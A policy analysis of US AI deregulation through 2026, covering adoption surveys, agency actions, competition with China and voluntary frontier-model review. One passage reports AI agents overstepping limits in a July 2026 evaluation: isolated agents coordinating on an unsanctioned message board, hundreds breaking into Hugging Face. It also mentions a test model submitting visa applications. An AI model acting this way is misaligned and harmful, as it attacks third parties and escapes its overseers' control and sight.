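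Neither of the top two reasons is a federal rule, so for the typical small business, repeal would probably matter less than a convincing demonstration of what AI could do for it. But the survey can miss the harm that worries the administration most, which is rules keeping products off the market. A trucking company might answer "not applicable" because no driverless truck is for sale, and rules may be part of the reason.

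It is also uncertain how slow adoption is, because estimates vary widely. The Federal Reserve's comparison includes estimates of 18 percent from the Census and 78 percent from the Atlanta Fed's survey of businesses. Much of the gap arises because the higher figure is weighted by employment, so it approximates the share of workers whose employers have adopted AI. The Chamber put generative AI use among small businesses at nearly 60 percent.

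The Census results also fit poorly with the Action Plan's claim that adoption is especially slow in large, established organizations. Between 50 and 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI. But the extent of use remains limited, with 57 percent of all adopters using AI in three or fewer business functions. The White House could reasonably answer that large organizations have adopted AI for easy tasks and avoided the harder ones.

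In May 2026, 33.9 percent of finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with about 14 percent of retailers and 19.8 percent of firms nationally, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The Chamber found some of its longest lists of burdens in finance, including federal guidance on bank models, which it says demands extensive documentation even for low-risk tools. If regulation were the main obstacle to adoption, one might expect heavily regulated industries like finance to lag.

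This comparison shows that heavy regulation does not prevent high adoption, but it cannot show that the rules have no effect. Banks work with text and numbers, which suit AI well, and might use even more of it under lighter rules. The survey also counts a bank as an AI user whether it uses AI to draft advertisements or to decide who gets a mortgage, though the lending rules affect only the mortgage decision.

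Advocates of regulation have made a similar comparison among states. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Laws and AI Adoption* (2025) found that states with AI laws had more online searches for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.46. At that strength, the presence of laws accounts statistically for about a fifth of the variation in searches among states, and the laws may not have caused even that much. California, for example, has a large technology industry, which could explain much of its legislators' attention to AI. Searching for a chatbot is also a weak measure of adoption.

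Experiments are better at isolating a cause. *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, by Larsen, describes an experiment in which Larsen and three coauthors gave managers information about different kinds of AI regulation. The information made managers take safety, privacy and bias more seriously but reduced their intention to adopt AI. The reduction was larger in firms with revenue below $10 million, which supports the administration's argument about small firms. This is the most direct evidence that regulation can discourage adoption. But the experiment is several years old and measured managers' intentions after they read about regulation, so it doesn't show how many firms existing federal rules deter today.

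More recently, AI adoption has roughly matched what businesses expected, with no sign of an unexpected obstacle. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government working paper described by TechInformed. But businesses may have already factored the rules into those forecasts.

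### What agencies have changed

The clearest early change was to the government's own use of AI. In April 2025, OMB replaced the two Biden-era memoranda with M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. The new memoranda put more emphasis on speed but kept some safeguards. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and provide human oversight, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The old and new memoranda are instructions to agencies, so replacing them did not remove any rule that binds private hospitals or banks.

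Other changes have mostly been guidance, waivers and enforcement decisions. In December 2024, before Trump took office, the FDA finalized its guidance on planning software changes in advance, and it updated that guidance in August 2025. In January 2026 it revised separate guidance so that more software that advises doctors falls outside its review. In June 2025 NHTSA moved to speed up its process for exempting self-driving cars, which had left General Motors waiting. The trucking regulator allowed beacons through a temporary waiver and left the rule on warning devices in force.

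The FTC has both imposed and lifted restrictions on AI companies. In February 2025 it finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised an untested "robot lawyer". In December 2025, citing the Action Plan, it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews. That decision lifted a restriction on one company but did not repeal a general rule.

None of these actions by the FDA, the two vehicle regulators or the FTC repealed a formal regulation, so they are quicker to adopt but easier for a later administration to reverse. Withdrawing guidance can also leave firms less certain. The Chamber complained in October 2025 that the Labor Department had removed its principles on AI and worker well-being from its website without making clear whether they still applied.

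Under Order 14192, OIRA counted 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones for fiscal 2025, a ratio of about 129 to 1. Clark's counting rules favor a high ratio because they define deregulatory actions much more broadly than regulatory ones. The total also covers every field of federal regulation, so it does not measure the number of obstacles to AI that agencies have removed.

The recent growth in AI use does not show what deregulation has achieved. The Census Bureau changed its main question about AI in November 2025, ten months after Trump signed Executive Order 14179, so its earlier and later figures are not directly comparable. A better test would compare companies that receive a waiver with similar companies that do not. The SANDBOX Act would require companies with waivers to report benefits, risks and harmful incidents, but it would rely on their own accounts and would not require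 a comparison group.

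## Competition with China and the oversight of the most powerful models

The evidence that federal rules slow adoption at home is thin, but officials also argue that even a small delay is too risky because China is close behind. The White House makes most of this argument in the introduction to the Action Plan. It claims that the country with the biggest AI "ecosystem" will set the standards the rest of the world follows and grow richer and militarily stronger. It concludes that the United States must innovate faster than its competitors and "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" that hold back its companies.

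On 8 June 2026, after leaving his post as AI czar, Sacks warned that overregulation could cost the United States its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). The introduction does not mention China by name or estimate the American lead.

The argument has four claims: the largest AI ecosystem brings large advantages, the American lead is short, federal rules slow American companies, and the government should therefore remove those rules. Each of the first three could be true without implying the next.

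### What the largest ecosystem is worth

A large AI industry helps a country set standards, but standards can also spread through regulation and open-weight models. The European Union has a much smaller AI industry than the United States, yet American companies must follow its AI Act to sell there. The White House acknowledges in the Action Plan that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could become global standards in some areas of business and academic research. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the most capable ones. A startup in Brazil may build on a Chinese model because it is free and good enough, and American rules on loans or medical devices do not affect that choice.

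The Action Plan compares the competition to the space race, which ended with a Moon landing. Competition over AI has no agreed end point, so a lead of a few months matters most if it compounds, for example because better models help a company build the next ones. The plan's introduction does not explain why the benefits of a lead would last. Setting standards can also involve cooperation with China, which endorsed the Carolina Principles along with the other G20 members.

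### How short the lead is

Sacks's estimate is close to an independent one from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

That period includes the nearly fifteen months when Biden's AI order was in force. American companies also kept their lead under the older rules on vehicles, lending and medical devices that the administration wants to change, though they might have led by more without those rules. Epoch's estimate compares each country's best models, so it does not show which country uses AI more widely.

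China has extensive AI rules of its own. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer the public a chatbot or similar service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. In practice, officials approve these services before launch. The services must also uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

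This is close to the advance approval that Sacks opposes in the United States, yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. Approval may still have slowed them, since they might have caught up without it. The Chinese measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A factory that uses a model to plan its own production faces fewer requirements than a company launching a chatbot, which fits the administration's view that rules should leave room for adoption.

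### Whether rules on everyday uses affect the race

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes chips, electricity, researchers and money. Neither the rule on warning triangles for stopped trucks nor the law requiring lenders to explain a refusal directly limits any of these. They could affect training indirectly, since a developer that sells less to banks has less to spend on its next model. But developers also sell to programmers, consumers and foreign companies, and the administration has not estimated how much revenue the rules cost them. Permits for data centers and power plants affect training more directly, and the Action Plan covers them in a separate part on infrastructure.

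The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a better case for including adoption in the race. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain lasting economic power by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, more than by inventing it first. On that view, a hospital's slowness to buy AI matters to national power even if it has no effect on the next model. China's government also treats adoption as a priority. In August 2025 it set a goal of more than 70 percent penetration for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027.

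But Ding attributes the spread of technology mainly to broad technical skills, so his argument supports training engineers at least as much as repealing rules. It also makes the case for repealing rules to compete with China depend on why American businesses do or don't adopt AI. If most small businesses do not use AI because they see no use for it, repealing federal rules will do little to spread it, however close the competition with China is.

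The connection between adoption and security is clearest inside the government. The White House wants the Defense Department and intelligence officials to regularly compare AI adoption by American and rival national security agencies. If vendors wait 8 to 12 months for the Defense Department's approval, as the Chamber reported, the delay could use up the whole lead Sacks described. That is a good reason to speed up military approvals, but a poor one for changing the rules for mortgage lenders.

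### Where the administration adds rules

The administration considers some regulation compatible with competing against China. A federal rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them.

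The new rule could have a large effect. Unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. A delay that long would matter far more to the race than any effect the administration has shown its rules on everyday uses of AI to have.

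The administration treats chips differently because, according to the Action Plan, computing power gives a rival both economic strength and new military capabilities, so denying it to adversaries is a matter of national security. The administration accepts that an export rule may cost American companies sales because the rule is meant to slow China down, whereas a domestic rule on hospitals or banks burdens Americans without slowing China.

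The distinction is reasonable, and Order 14192 allows for it by exempting national security regulations from the ten-for-one rule. But it means that competition with China is an argument for some rules as well as against others. Officials also have to judge which chip rules help. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Supporters say such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while opponents say the sales help China build better models.

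### The June order and voluntary review

The administration has also had to decide whether competition with China rules out government review of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump planned to sign an order on such reviews on 21 May 2026 but canceled the event, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a narrower version on 2 June, without a ceremony. Under the earlier draft, the government would have asked for access to models 90 days before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under the final order, it asks for access no more than 30 days before release.

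Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 responded to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had revealed serious weaknesses in computer security. Most of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cyber defense. Among other things, it directs agencies to strengthen government networks and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes.

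Its section on frontier models gives several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review, which would work as follows:

1. The government uses classified tests to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and sets a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides.
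3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can improve their defenses.

The order does not require developers to take part, set a safety standard that models must meet, or give the government power to block a release. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A later order or an act of Congress could still create such a requirement.

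The change from 90 days to 30 matters if the American lead is only six to nine months, as Sacks says. Delaying every new model by 90 days would use up a third to a half of that lead, while a 30-day delay would use up 11 to 17 percent. The lead would shrink only once, however, if developers keep training the next model during each review, because every release would then be late by the same 30 days. The actual delay could be shorter, because a company can run its own final tests while the government has access.

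During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The June order was poorly suited to this kind of incident. Its review is timed to a model's release, but these agents caused harm during testing. The order also makes it a priority for the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution works when a criminal directs an agent to attack, but it is harder to apply when a company's agents attack a target nobody chose for them.

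### The September order and the industry accord

Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their communications, reports and policy documents. The new term covers the same technology as the existing legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order adds no oversight, and existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

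The order could eventually have a practical effect because it asks Kratsios to propose a federal definition of super intelligence for Congress to enact. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Kratsios had 60 days to do so. A definition helps determine which systems a law covers, so narrowing or broadening it could change companies' obligations even if Congress changed nothing else.

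AI executives signed a separate accord with the White House the same day. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests there is no legal penalty for breaking it, though companies that value good relations with the White House may well honor it.

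### Divisions among officials

Officials disagree about how much oversight the most powerful models need. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight. They have supported the voluntary reviews, which the Commerce Department manages and has already used for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, are more wary and worry that new regulation or a slowdown in development would reduce the competition that the leading AI companies face.

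Kratsios has said that companies that fear their own models can stop building them. Any one company can, but if it stops alone, it loses ground to those that continue. The administration makes the same argument against the United States slowing down while China continues. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has joined Sacks in ruling out an "FDA for AI".

Scott Kupor, who directs the federal government's personnel office, told Curi that the worst approach would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory system on it. This is a good objection to writing today's technical tests into a statute, but a weaker one to a law that sets a duty, such as reporting a serious incident within three days, and lets an agency update the technical details. The June order already takes a similar approach by requiring agencies to "develop and maintain" their tests.

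Kupor and other officials expect that outside audits and reports to corporate boards will restrain AI companies, because ignoring them could create liability under securities law. The risk of liability gives directors an incentive to act on bad news. But securities law mainly protects investors from being misled, and a model can endanger people who own no shares in the company that built it.

AI companies have complained that ad hoc government review is worse than settled rules, which let a company know in advance what the government will test, how long the review will last and whether its rivals must go through it too. The June order limits the government's access to 30 days, but the tests are classified and a rival can decline to take part. A voluntary system can therefore be less predictable than a mandatory one. Still, a company that prefers settled rules may also prefer rules that smaller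 competitors cannot afford to follow, as Sacks and Michael fear.

### The task force

In October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, whose other leaders include Kupor and Michael. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Congress has given it no authority, so it depends on the existing powers of the president and the agencies.

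The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it must use that time to work out how the government should handle the technology. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the task force's leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

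Michael is to build a system for AI developers to report breaches, hacks and other problems early. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Kratsios and Sacks, who both oppose heavy regulation, co-chair the president's council of science advisers and may have considerable influence over the report. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, so the warning to companies carries no obvious penalty. Kupor told Curi that one possible outcome was to divide AI regulation among existing agencies, much as Kratsios has favored since 2025.

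### Whether this reverses the 2025 case

Some critics see the June order as a reversal. Democratic Senator Mark Warner said the administration was redoing work it had hastily dismantled, according to the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror. He has a point, because Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that requirement and, sixteen months later, asked developers to provide access voluntarily. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the June order the administration's "first direct engagement" with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

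However, the administration never argued that the government should ignore these models. The White House's Action Plan of July 2025 includes a section on evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and promises in its introduction to monitor AI for "emerging and unforeseen risks". The June order also repeats much of the deregulatory case, praising the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of its predecessor.

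The events of 2026 weaken two of the administration's domestic arguments for frontier models. Officials had said that existing laws and sector regulators could handle AI, but no sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that attacks other companies' computers. Officials had also wanted to wait until the effects of products were clear before regulating them. The June review is instead meant to find dangerous cyber capabilities before release.

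The 2025 case for rolling back rules on ordinary uses of AI is largely unchanged. Neither order adds a requirement for hospitals, lenders or trucking companies, and neither restores one that agencies have removed. A bank does not have to consult the NSA before using a model to screen loan applications. If serious incidents deepen public distrust of AI, oversight of frontier models might even help adoption.

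The China argument is less relevant to those ordinary uses than the administration suggests. It applies most directly to the release of frontier models, where a month's delay can be compared with a lead of six to nine months. Trump first refused, but then decided that giving the government up to 30 days of access to these models was worth the risk.
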